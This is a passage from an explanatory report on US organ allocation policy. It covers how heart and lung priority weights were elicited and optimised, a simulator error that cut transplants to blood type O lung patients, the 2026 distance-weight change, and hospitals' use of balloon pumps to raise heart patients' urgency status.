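The heart committee meant to use its survey as one input among several. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were to search for good combinations of weights, and the SRTR was to simulate the results. Neither step led to a policy. In July 2025, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025), HRSA paused the work until further notice, and members worried that a long pause would make their data obsolete. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) ties the pause to the completion of corrective work, some of it on organs allocated out of sequence. If the committee resumes, its survey answers will date from early 2024, and the waiting list has changed since then.

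### The weight for prior living donors

A prior living donor is someone who gave an organ, usually a kidney, while alive. In the heart survey this trait ranked third, ahead of biological difficulty and good results after the transplant. Its weight of 14.1% means that, with other traits equal, a prior donor would outrank a non-donor whose urgency was higher by up to 38% of the urgency scale (14.1/37.4). The weight is not the share of hearts that prior donors would receive, because very few of them ever need one.

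Anagnostides and colleagues cite a weight of 13.9% for the same trait. This figure probably hasn't been adjusted for the mix of respondents, since averaging Messick's group results, weighted by group size, gives about 13.95%. They argue that for a fixed pool of patients the weight should apparently be zero. Having once given a kidney does not make a heart patient sicker or more likely to benefit, so the priority takes a heart from someone who may need it more without increasing the total benefit. But the promise of priority may persuade more people to donate organs. Since living people cannot donate hearts, the extra organs would mostly go to patients waiting for kidneys or livers. A simulator of heart allocation with a fixed list of donors would count the harm to other heart patients but none of this benefit.

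The respondents may not have had this in mind. The heart committee had expected a lower weight, and attributed the result to the many responses from patients and caregivers, who would want to encourage donation. Messick's figures do not support this explanation. Patients and caregivers were only a fifth of respondents, and they gave the trait 13.8%, the same as hospital staff. The general public gave it the most, at 14.9%.

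The public comments that accompany OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) contain several reasons for giving priority to past living donors. The OPTN's Living Donor Committee supported the priority as a way to acknowledge altruism and as a matter of reciprocity, and noted that it would apply to very few people. An attendee at a regional meeting thought it promoted trust in the system. An anonymous heart recipient thought it made sense to encourage donation because that enlarged the pool of organs, but worried about candidates who could never have afforded the time off work to donate. A network of children's hospitals said that children almost never serve as living donors and so could not earn the points.

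If the priority turned out to persuade nobody to donate, the supply argument for it would fail, but the reciprocity argument would still hold, because the debt is for something the donor has already done. The survey produced a single weight for both reasons. An outcome-level question could separate them, for instance by asking people whether they would still want the priority if it led to no extra donations.

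Reciprocity is also the hardest case for the means and ends argument. Someone who believes that donors have earned a place near the front of the queue sees that priority as an end in itself, right in any pool, rather than as a guess at how to reach a better total. Designers can still express it as an outcome, such as the share of prior donors who receive a heart, but only if they think to include it. None of the six objectives in Zilberstein and colleagues' heart study rewards past donation, so a policy optimised for them would not favour these patients for having donated.

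### Asking about outcomes: the heart study

Clinical experts helped Zilberstein and colleagues choose the six objectives. Each is an outcome of the whole system, and the program converts it to a scale on which higher is better.

| Objective | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life years gained per donor | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
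| Patients who receive a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average miles a heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Life years gained are the extra years a recipient can expect to live compared with staying on the waiting list. Patients count as biologically disadvantaged if they have blood type O or antibodies that would react against more than half of donors.

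In each question, participants saw two complete sets of results and either chose one or answered that they were too close to call. The screen also showed rates as numbers of people. In one example, option B offered 0.7 more life years per donor than option A and raised survival on the list from 53.5% to 67.4%, which meant 692 fewer deaths a year. But 95 fewer patients would receive a transplant within a year, and the rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients would fall by 5.5 percentage points. Someone with the mean weights would prefer B by about 0.08, almost entirely because of survival.

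The questions came from a two-phase algorithm, which starts with every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the first phase, it finds a central point among the remaining sets and constructs two outcomes that a person with those weights would like equally. The outcomes differ in the direction in which the remaining weights are most uncertain. Either choice the participant makes rules out a large part of the remaining sets, with a small allowance for misjudgement. This phase is efficient at first, but it can stall before it reaches the required precision, and nobody can guarantee in advance how many questions it will take.

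If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, the second phase begins. The program has a grid of millions of hypothetical outcomes, all of the same length, so finding a person's favourite among them amounts to finding their weights. The program discards every outcome that the earlier answers rule out, draws a random sample from the rest and has the participant sort it through pairwise comparisons. It uses the sorted order to identify many unsampled outcomes that are worse than the current favourite, and discards these too. Even without the first phase, each round would remove at least half of the candidates on average. The rounds continue until few enough candidates are left to compare directly.

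In simulations with six objectives and error-free answers, the second phase alone needed more than 100 questions to reach high precision, and the first phase alone needed up to about 50. Random questions had not reached that precision after 250. The two phases combined needed nearly as few questions as Ge and colleagues' algorithm. When the simulated answers contained errors, the combined method's estimates were 30% closer to the truth than that algorithm's, so Zilberstein and colleagues chose the combined method for real people.

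Twenty-six people completed the study, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up after 8.3 questions on average. The researchers excluded them, so the weights leave out nearly half of those who started. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more comfortable with tables of percentages, and nobody knows whether they also had different values. The 26 came from academic communities, 14 held doctorates, and only one lived in the American South.

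The standard deviations in the table are large. Participants disagreed most about survival on the list, and for biologically disadvantaged patients the standard deviation exceeds the mean, which implies that most people gave them little weight and a few gave them a lot. Another 26 people from the same communities would probably produce mean weights within a few hundredths of these, but a group of transplant patients or surgeons might not. The researchers average the weights, which amounts to maximising the sum of the participants' utilities, and note that the weights could be combined in other ways.

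Each participant answered ten further questions. The fitted weights agreed with 80% of the clear preferences. They agreed with 197 of all 260 answers (75.8%) if "too close to call" counts as correct only when the two utilities are exactly equal. Coin tosses would match about half of the answers.

The comparison with language models uses 130 of these answers, from the 13 participants who had written explanations. Three models, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral 7B and GPT-6 Luna, each predicted the answers under three setups.

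| Information given to the model | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, with the fitted weights as a guide | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| The same, but the weights decide clear cases alone | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The best arrangement fell short of the weights' 82.3% by only four answers, so the comparison cannot show that the weights are better than a good language model. At least two of the models were small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the explanations.

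### What the optimised policy gained

The researchers next looked for a policy that does well under the mean weights. A program first calculates the best possible allocation for a past period, using data on every donor and patient who arrived during it. A neural network then learns to imitate these choices without data on future arrivals. When a heart arrives, each compatible patient gets a score that combines their predicted life years gained with a correction from the network for the other five objectives.

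On records from April to December 2019, the current US policy had a utility of 0.308, the optimised policy 0.441 and the allocation with perfect foresight 0.466. A greedy policy, which always chooses the patient with the most life years to gain and does not use the survey, reached 0.430.

Readers can reproduce these figures from the mean weights and the scales. For the current policy, survival on the list was 87.3%. On a scale from 50% to 100%, that scores (87.3 − 50)/50 = 0.746, which is multiplied by the mean weight of 0.28 to contribute 0.209 to the policy's utility. The other objectives work the same way, except for distance. The method is described as putting every objective on a scale from 0 to 1, but the published utilities can be reproduced only if distance is entered as minus miles/1,000.

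| Objective | Current policy | Contribution | Optimised policy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 4.53 | −0.010 | 10.10 | 0.111 |
| Survival on the list | 87.3% | 0.209 | 87.4% | 0.209 |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 0.011 | 47.5% | 0.015 |
| Socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 0.058 | 66.2% | 0.069 |
| Biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 0.064 | 59.5% | 0.066 |
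| Miles | 610 | −0.024 | 731 | −0.029 |
| Total | | 0.308 | | 0.441 |

Life years have the greatest weight of any objective, but they contribute negatively to the current policy's total because they fall just below the bottom of their scale. Setting that contribution to zero would raise the total to 0.318.

Zilberstein and colleagues report each policy's utility as a ratio to the utility with perfect foresight, which is 0.66 for the current policy and 0.95 for theirs. The ratio of 0.66 depends on where the scales start. If distance were scored from 0 at 1,000 miles to 1 at 0 miles, every policy's utility would rise by 0.04, and the ratio would become 0.348/0.506 = 0.69. If every percentage and the life years were also counted from zero, with the value of each extra point or year unchanged, every policy's utility would rise by about 0.57 and the ratio would be about 0.85. No participant's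 choice between any two outcomes would differ under these scales, so the claim that the current policy achieves only two-thirds of what is possible is partly a matter of convention.

Differences between utilities do not depend on where the scales start. The gap between the current policy and perfect foresight is 0.158. The optimised policy improves on the current policy by 0.133, which closes 84% of that gap, and the greedy policy closes 77%. Under 2019 conditions, then, using the elicited weights instead of maximising life years added 0.011, mostly through more transplants for disadvantaged patients.

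Most of the improvement in the table comes from life years, which account for 0.121 of the 0.133. Survival on the list has the second-highest weight but contributes almost nothing to the difference, because the policies' survival rates ranged only from 87.3% to 87.6%. Distance is the only objective on which the optimised policy does worse. If the other five weights kept their proportions, distance would need about 54% of the total weight before the current policy came out ahead. Moderate errors in the mean weights would therefore not reverse the ranking, but a person who put 0.9 on survival and 0.1 on distance would prefer the current policy.

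### How much change the study tested

Zilberstein and colleagues designed the utility for reuse on new feasible sets, but their experiment was a narrower test. They trained the network on data from January to March 2019 and tested it on the following nine months. A policy that had only memorised the winter's donors would have done badly, so the result is evidence that the network learned something general. However, the rules for ranking heart patients had last changed in October 2018, so they were the same in both periods, and the hospitals were much the same.

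The survival models make the test less useful as a forecast. The researchers fitted these models, which estimate life years gained, to registry data from 1987 to 2022, including 60,055 transplants. That period includes the test months and the three years after them. A designer in March 2019 would have had only older data and might have made worse predictions. Errors in the models also might not show up in the comparison with perfect foresight, because both allocations use the same estimates. If the models overstated the benefit for some group of patients, both allocations would favour that group, and the optimised policy would still appear close to the best.

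A change in conditions could matter most for the weight on survival. In 2019 this weight hardly affected the choice between policies, so an error in it would have been harmless. If donation fell sharply and the policies still available had survival rates anywhere from 70% to 85%, the difference between the extremes would be worth 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 of utility, compared with less than 0.002 in 2019. A weight of 0.20 instead of 0.28 would then reduce that difference by 0.024, which is more than the difference between the optimised and greedy policies in the published test. Participants disagreed about the survival weight more than about any other.

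The study therefore supports the claim that a policy fitted to one quarter can last for the rest of the year. It does not test whether weights elicited for one set of options lead to good choices from a very different set. Some of the objectives, such as distance and a high transplant rate, are also partly means to other ends, which weakens the claim that the weights will carry over. People want a high transplant rate largely because transplants lengthen lives. If mechanical pumps improved enough that patients could live well for years while waiting, the weight of 0.12 on a transplant within a year would be too high.

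### The case for asking about patients

Doctors, patients and families can imagine two people who need a heart. Few of them have ever chosen between 9.7 and 10.4 life years per donor, and a person who cannot picture the difference may answer by counting how many rows favour each option. The OPTN's survey collected 702 responses to its comparisons of traits. Zilberstein and colleagues lost nearly half of their participants, although they reported much more than the OPTN did about how well their method worked for those who remained. But concrete questions do not ensure that people understand the consequences of their answers. Some participants in the regional meetings found the OPTN's questions unclear, and others feared that not everyone had understood what their choices implied.

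A more serious argument is that weights on outcomes are harder to turn into a policy than weights on patient traits. With weights on traits, adding up each candidate's points gives a ranking almost immediately. Weights on outcomes require a simulator to predict the outcome of each policy, and the result is only as good as the prediction. *Learning Potentials*, by Zilberstein and colleagues, uses a model in which the policy assigns each heart to a patient or discards it, and no hospital can decline. But hospitals accept fewer than 1% of heart offers, according to Anagnostides and colleagues, and their reasons for declining may change with the policy. Hospitals can also refuse offers made under a ranking by traits, but building the ranking doesn't require predicting those refusals.

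In the heart study, the gain in life years from 4.53 to 10.10 comes entirely from the survival models' forecasts, because nobody observes how long a recipient would have lived without the transplant. If none of that gain appeared in practice, the optimised policy's lead over the current one would shrink from 0.133 to about 0.013, and even that depends on the simulated transplant rates.

Both kinds of question leave an allocation system partly exposed to distribution shift. Patient-level weights can go out of date without any visible error, because the score still produces rankings and has no target to check them against. An outcome-level objective gives designers a target to compare with actual results, but they need a simulator accurate enough to choose a policy that meets it. Which risk is greater depends on how quickly the pool and supply are changing and how well the simulator has predicted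 past changes.

The OPTN's lung committee combined the two approaches when it chose how many points to give children. According to Messick, it settled on 20% of the total weight because an optimisation analysis had found that this would probably achieve the transplant rate the committee wanted for children, and that a higher weight would add little. The 20% was calculated for a particular waiting list and donor supply, so if the number of children on the list or the supply of small lungs changed, the committee would need to recalculate the weight needed to achieve that transplant rate.

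## What happened when the US lung score was put into use?

The 20% for children is one of nine weights in the composite allocation score, which took effect on 9 March 2023. The score's first years are a rare record of how weights based partly on people's judgements work for real patients. The OPTN has changed the score twice in that time, once to correct a mistake and once to shorten the journeys lungs make.

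### How the OPTN arrived at the weights

Under the previous system, software sorted the candidates for each lung into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance, and compared their medical scores only within a class. Miller (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, gives the example of a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor, with the donor's own blood type, who came ahead of a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away with a compatible but different type. In December 2018 the OPTN's board decided to replace such boundaries for every organ with a single score for each candidate, an approach called continuous distribution. Lungs went first because the OPTN already had formulas for a lung patient's expected survival with and without a transplant.

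The lung committee began with a survey that used the analytic hierarchy process, and 196 people responded. It also had the revealed preference analysis of the old rules, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated how transplant rates would vary with the weights. The SRTR then simulated possible policies in two rounds. In the second, which ended in May 2021, it tested weights of 10, 15 and 20 out of 100 for "placement efficiency", which favours candidates near the donor, and gave urgency either the same weight as survival after the transplant or twice as much. The committee chose 10 for efficiency and equal weights for urgency and survival. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a consortium of New York patients and transplant staff recalls that the committee kept the efficiency weight low because simulations showed that this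 reduced deaths among the sickest candidates.

| Attribute | Weight from March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list over one year | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after the transplant | 25 |
| Under 18 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Travel costs | 5 |
| Other effects of distance | 5 |

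A weight is only the maximum number of points an attribute can earn. A candidate's actual points are the weight multiplied by a rating from 0 to 1, and the committee had to choose a scale for each rating. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how it did this for blood type. Let x be the share of donors whose lungs a candidate cannot take. Among donors from 2019, x was 0.5002 for type O candidates, 0.3828 for type B, 0.1396 for type A and 0 for type AB. The committee put these shares through a steep curve:

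rating = (100ˣ − 1) / 99

A type O candidate's rating was therefore 0.091, which earned 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points. A type A candidate received 0.0455. The committee used the same curve for blood type, antibodies and height, to give the largest bonus to people who can accept almost no donors. But nobody's blood type rules out much more than half of donors, so no candidate could receive even a tenth of the 5 points for blood type. The scale mattered more than the weight, and a survey about how much each attribute should count does not determine the scale.

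The committee had considered giving type O candidates more points. It decided against this because the SRTR's simulation predicted that their transplant rate would rise under every policy it was considering, and extra points might have put candidates with other blood types at a disadvantage.

### The first three months

The committee received its first monitoring report in July 2023. Deaths on the waiting list had fallen and surgeons were doing 15.9% more lung transplants, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. About a third of the transplants went to candidates in the most urgent category. The results for type O patients, however, were the opposite of the prediction.

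| Measure | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who died or became too sick for a transplant | 52 | 30 |
| Transplants to type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |
| Median distance from donor to transplant hospital (nautical miles) | 193 | 344 |
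| Registrations with at least one exception request | 38 | 120 |

The shares imply that transplants to patients of all other blood types rose by about 38%. Type O patients waited longer, and Swanner reports that they had more urgency points than other patients by the time they received a transplant. They had not been more urgent when they joined the list.

In an exception request, a hospital asks a national review board to give a patient more points than the formula does. The rise in requests from 38 to 120 probably overstates the change in hospitals' behaviour, because the new system allowed exceptions for several factors at once, while the old one allowed only one per candidate. Still, some hospitals were clearly trying to make up for points they thought their patients lacked. By mid-August the board had approved 16 exceptions for biological disadvantages such as blood type.

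### An error that looked like a shift

When SRTR staff investigated the gap between prediction and outcome, they found that their simulator had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Type O candidates did well in the simulation because they had the most blood type points and none of the disadvantage that the points were supposed to offset. The software that matches real organs had always screened blood types correctly, and no patient received an incompatible lung because of the error.

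The OPTN/SRTR annual report on lungs attributes the fall in type O transplants to the end of the rule that favoured type O candidates for type O lungs. The new score instead gave them 0.41 points out of 100 more than type A candidates, an advantage that small differences in urgency or distance could outweigh. The simulator didn't cause the fall, but its error hid it from the committee and removed the committee's reason for giving type O candidates more points.

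The prediction would have been wrong even if nothing around the policy had changed. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list both before and after the score took effect, and the blood types they could accept lungs from were the same as in 2021. The failure looks like distribution shift because a policy that had done well on past records did badly in use. One way to tell a simulator error from distribution shift is to correct the simulator and run it again on the old records. If it then predicts the disappointing result, the cause was an error, but if it still predicts success, something in the world has probably changed.

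Even if the survey had measured everyone's values perfectly, the committee would still have chosen its policy based on false predictions.

### The repair

Once the OPTN knew the cause, it opened a public comment period of two weeks instead of the usual 45 days or more. Its board approved new points on 22 September 2023, and they took effect five days later.

The committee used two kinds of analysis to choose the points. The MIT team corrected the blood type fault in a 2015 version of the simulator, because waiting for a newer version would have delayed the repair. The SRTR took real match runs from March to July 2023, re-sorted the candidates under each proposed scale, and assumed that the lungs would go to the candidate now ranked where a hospital had originally accepted them. The second method uses recent data but cannot account for changes in what hospitals accept.

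The analyses showed that changing the scale helped type O candidates more than raising the weight on blood type did, and added fewer deaths overall. The committee then compared several scales.

| Blood type scale | Points for O | Points for B | Points for A | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use from March 2023 | 0.455 | 0.244 | 0.046 | 359 |
| Same ratings, shallower curve | 0.834 | 0.506 | 0.118 | 408 (estimated) |
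| Same ratings, straight line | 2.501 | 1.914 | 0.698 | 399 (estimated) |
| Stretched to 5 points, shallower curve | 5 | 2.238 | 0.303 | 409 (estimated) |
| Stretched to 5 points, straight line | 5 | 3.826 | 1.395 | 467 (estimated) |

It adopted the shallower curve, stretched so that type O gets the full 5 points. The new curve divides each x by 0.5002, which gives type O a value of 1, and uses a base of 25 instead of 100. This raised a type O candidate's advantage over a type A candidate from 0.41 points to 4.70.

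Two other proposals would have given type O candidates a bonus equal to the urgency points that certain lung patients had at the time of their transplants that spring. The committee rejected these because the bonus would have needed frequent updates, and it did not want to be "chasing" solutions. The points it chose are based on the share of donors that a blood type rules out, which changes slowly. This is one of the few times in the score's history that the committee explicitly chose an option because it would last longer as conditions changed. The drawback is that the points do not respond to how many type O patients are waiting.

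In the first three months after the repair, transplants to type O patients rose by 11.6%, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The median distance was 417 nautical miles, close to the estimate of 409.

### Did the repair work?

A rise in one quarter could have had other causes, such as more type O donors. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison of 2,803 adults who were on the list at some point between 10 March and 26 September 2023 with 2,759 who were on it during a period of equal length after the repair. The study modelled each patient's transplant rate, adjusting for urgency, expected survival after the transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre, to approximate a trial that assigned the two scores at random.

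Before the repair, type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of similar type A candidates. Afterwards they received them at 0.52 times the same type A benchmark, a 29% rise in the type O rate (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). No other blood type's rate changed significantly. Type O candidates still had the lowest rate, but the score was never meant to equalise the rates, because urgency and expected survival count for up to 50 points and blood type for only 5.

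Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the repaired score had been in use from the start. They applied the later transplant rates to the earlier patients, scaled to keep the total number of transplants the same. About 58 transplants would have moved to type O patients (confidence interval 35 to 81), about 48 of them from type A patients and the rest from type B. There would have been 4.6 fewer deaths among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B, leaving total deaths almost unchanged (104.6 instead of 104.5).

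The repair made access fairer but did not reduce deaths on the waiting list overall, so an analyst who counted only those deaths would have had no reason to prefer it. The estimate of deaths depends on a simplified model, in which a patient's risk of dying depends only on urgency and expected survival after the transplant. The model also predicts more deaths in the earlier period than the 92 that occurred, so the comparison between its two totals is more trustworthy than either total.

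The main weakness is that other changes in or after autumn 2023 could have affected the results. For example, hospitals recovered more lungs from type O donors from February 2024. The researchers found essentially the same effect when they used only the first four months of each period, which ended before that increase. They all work with the SRTR, whose simulator contained the original error, so a replication by an outside group would be useful.

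Their data also show that type O patients made up 48.9% of the earlier group but 54.1% of the later one. This is probably an induced shift, because type O patients accumulated on the list while others received transplants, as low-scoring patients did in Freedman and colleagues' simulated kidney exchange. The patient population was therefore different when the repaired score came into use than when the first score was introduced in March.

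The gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates also narrowed after the repair. Before it, a candidate 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42, although nobody had changed the points for height. When one attribute gains points in a weighted sum, every other attribute counts for relatively less, and the effects depend on which attributes occur together in patients.

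### How many transplants did type O patients lose?

The error became widely known only in 2024, when the Chicago Tribune published *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*. According to the newspaper, the OPTN had estimated the loss at about 35 transplants in the first three months and did not raise this estimate in its six-month report. A team from the University of Colorado calculated that type O patients probably missed out on 138 transplants because of the error.

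Much of the gap may come from the two sides' different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The six-month report counted 601 type O transplants, down 45 from 646 before. But lung transplants as a whole rose by 11.2% over the same months. If type O patients had shared equally in that rise, they would have received about 718, and the loss would be 117. Lyden and colleagues' figure of 58 instead comes from comparing the original score with the repaired one, under which type O patients still do worse than others.

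None of these figures measures deaths. Under the new score, even before it was corrected, the death rate of type O patients on the waiting list fell by about 32%, although their transplant rate also fell by about 15%. The new score was better at finding the sickest patients of every blood type. Lyden and colleagues did not adjust these figures for differences between patients, so they are rough. They also leave out some of the harm. Robert Reed, who directs the lung transplant programme at the University of Maryland, told the newspaper that type O transplants there had fallen by roughly half, and that patients who deteriorate while waiting recover less well afterwards.

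The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the OPTN had buried the error in the middle of its six-month report, and called the disclosure "hidden in plain sight". The OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that nobody could accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant under another policy. It kept its own analysis of the cause confidential, saying this encourages staff to be candid. The OPTN is partly right about prediction, since the number of transplants does depend on the alternative policy, but that is a reason to publish a range with its assumptions.

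Outcomes for patients as a whole improved in the first year. OPTN (2024) reported that the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the list, and that deaths and removals for sickness fell from 24 to 17. These are national averages, which can improve a good deal even when outcomes get worse for the largest group of patients.

### Longer journeys and the pause for other organs

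Distance followed a different course from blood type. Some increase was inevitable because the new score removed the old 250-mile boundaries, but the median distance kept rising, from 344 nautical miles in the first three months to 379 in the summer of 2023 and 417 after the repair. By November 2025 it was about 500, according to figures the committee's chair quoted in the OPTN (2025) minutes of 13 November.

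The points for distance were the same throughout. The repair explains part of the increase, because type O candidates could now be offered lungs from further away, but the rise before it and most of the rise since must have had other causes. The most likely are changes in which lungs hospitals accept (a practice shift) and in which donors are available (a supply shift). The minutes do not show how much each contributed, and the 2025 figure comes from a different database.

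Miller's proposal predicted that the new score would reduce the share of lung recoveries that require a flight. The early report measured distance, not flights, but such a large increase in distance makes that prediction look doubtful. The blood type error may have contributed to the prediction too. In a simulator where every lung suits every candidate, each donor has more eligible patients nearby, so lungs don't need to travel as far.

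When lungs travel farther, each allocation involves more hospitals, and HRSA came to see this as one reason procurement staff were giving more lungs to patients out of sequence. It concluded that the problem might spread as other organs adopted scores. The 2025 pause that stopped the heart committee's work therefore also covered the scores that other committees were developing for kidneys, pancreases and livers. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that out-of-sequence allocation affects every type of organ, so the agency wanted to review the problems of existing policies before anyone developed new ones. In August HRSA (2025) asked the OPTN for a remedy for lungs and a plan to monitor the next organ to adopt a score.

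This made the lung score a test case for the others. When the OPTN's board debated changing it in November, members discussed how the decision would affect restarting work on the other organs.

### The new weights

HRSA's preferred remedy was to favour patients closer to the donor. An agency representative told the lung committee that the aim was to align allocation with the National Organ Transplant Act, and that continuous distribution would make it easy to adjust the policy later if problems emerged. On 13 November 2025 the committee asked for simulations of three new distance scales, and it had to give its advice four days later, on 17 November.

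The best option raised the efficiency weight from 10 to 15 and gave distant candidates a much smaller share of the points. In the simulations, this shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles, and the first 25 places of a typical match run included 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. The transplant rate of type O patients hardly changed, but the rate for the shortest candidates, which was already the lowest, may have fallen a little further.

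The simulations could not estimate the benefit that HRSA wanted. An attendee at the 13 November meeting pointed out that nobody can model whether staff will follow the match run more closely, because this depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The committee was therefore weighing a simulated drawback against a benefit for which it had no estimate. Its members also knew that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had fallen in recent months without any change in the score.

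All 12 members who voted recommended leaving the weights alone while they monitored the trend, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes of 17 November. Nine said they would choose the option with a weight of 15 if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained. Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15. The OPTN (2025) minutes of that meeting record a concern that the recent improvement might last only as long as people felt watched.

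The change took effect in May 2026. It multiplied every other weight by 85/90, so that the total remained 100.

| Component | March 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after the transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Children and prior living donors | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Efficiency counts 1.59 times as much as before relative to everything else (1.5 ÷ 0.944), while urgency still counts five times as much as blood type. The OPTN also replaced the two old distance scales with a single one, which can matter more than the weight.

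Suppose a type O candidate 800 miles from the donor competes with an otherwise identical type A candidate next to the donor hospital. Under the old scales, the distant candidate received about 70% of the 10 points for distance, a deficit of 3, but had a 4.70-point advantage for blood type and so ranked first. Under the committee's fallback scale, a distant candidate may receive only 25% of the points for distance. With a weight of 15, the deficit could be as large as 11.25, while the blood type advantage is only 4.44. The type A candidate would then rank first, by up to 6.8 points.

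Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) describes a study that looked for such effects in data on 3,917 adult candidates at 61 centres. When the researchers re-ranked the candidates under the amended policy, 23.9% of those previously in the top ten places dropped out of them, and candidates who are hard to match, including those with type O blood, fell further than others. Under the previous weights, centres in the West already had about 30% fewer donors effectively available than centres in the Midwest, and the new weights widened the regional gaps.

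The study also found that effective availability would fall in every region. This follows largely from the definition, because the measure gives less weight to more distant donors, the new policy reduces that weight more steeply, and the number of lungs stays the same. The changes in rank are more informative, but they are modelled, and patients who drop on the list do not always miss out on a transplant. This may be why the committee's simulation showed almost no change in the type O transplant rate. Maryam Valapour, who speaks for the study, also represented the SRTR at the committee's November meetings, where SRTR staff warned that the new weights could undercut the points for biological disadvantages.

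### The objections, and what the change means

Patient groups objected to both the decision and how the board made it. In a letter supported by 17 other organisations, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself, and that the new weights would increase deaths among patients who are hard to match. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later said that the OPTN had shown neither that there was a problem nor that the remedy would work. The New York consortium asked for an analysis of the effects on each region before the change became permanent. Public comment opened only after the board had voted, and closed on 3 July 2026.

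The groups are right that the board overrode its experts, though it adopted the weight that most of them had called the least bad. Their claim about deaths goes further than the simulations, which found a small rise that could be chance. Even a small rise would matter, though. One attendee at the 13 November meeting dismissed the likely effect of a substantially higher efficiency weight as only two more deaths per 100 years of waiting. The new score had lowered the rate by seven in its first year, so an increase of two would undo more than a quarter of that reduction.

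HRSA told the committee that it would take about two months to get useful data on a change, because procurement organisations have 30 days to report on each match run. An SRTR representative warned that deaths on the list are too rare to show a clear difference that quickly, and that patients might instead be sicker when they received their transplants. The law firm Hall Render (2025) reported that UNOS had paused its monitoring of the lung and heart policies during the government shutdown of October 2025.

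It is hard to say whether the new weights reflect a revised view of what matters. Nobody repeated the survey, so there is no evidence that the public or the patients had come to care more about distance. HRSA and the board made the change because they expected shorter journeys to simplify allocation and make staff more likely to follow the match run. As with the priority for prior living donors, there may be a second reason for the weight, which is that the board values short journeys in themselves. Unless it does, the extra five points should lapse once staff follow the match run equally well without them. The board will have to decide whether to keep the points, because the emergency change expires 12 months after it took effect unless the board adopts it permanently.

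## What if hospitals change their behaviour because of the policy?

The OPTN's board gave distance more weight partly because it wanted procurement staff to behave differently. Policies also change behaviour in ways their designers do not want. When a policy gives priority to patients with a certain feature, hospitals have a reason to produce that feature in more patients, and the policy then applies to a different population from the one it was designed for. The best-documented shift of this kind in American transplantation followed the 2018 heart policy.

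### The balloon pump

An intra-aortic balloon pump is a balloon on a catheter that inflates and deflates in the body's main artery to help a failing heart. In October 2018 the OPTN replaced its three urgency tiers for adult heart patients with six statuses, which depend largely on the treatment a patient is receiving. A patient with a balloon pump could qualify for status 2, the second most urgent, while a stable patient with a long-term implanted pump moved down to status 4. *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation* (Huckaby, Seese and colleagues, 2020) found that, among adults who received hearts between 2013 and 2019, the share who had waited on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% before the change to 24.9% after it. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) uses a different count and gives a rise from 13% to nearly 40%.

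Committees wrote these tiers. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024), they considered a numerical score like those for livers and lungs but abandoned it because it would have taken too long to develop and heart devices were changing too fast. Nobody had fitted a utility function to people's answers, so the case is not evidence that a learned utility failed, but the same mechanism can affect any policy, learned or written by hand, that rewards a feature clinicians control.

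Clinicians control this feature because they often have a choice of treatment. *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019) describes a patient with low blood pressure and a weak heart whom some doctors would put on a balloon pump and others on inotropes, drugs that help the heart muscle pump. The balloon pump gives the patient status 2, and inotropes give status 3.

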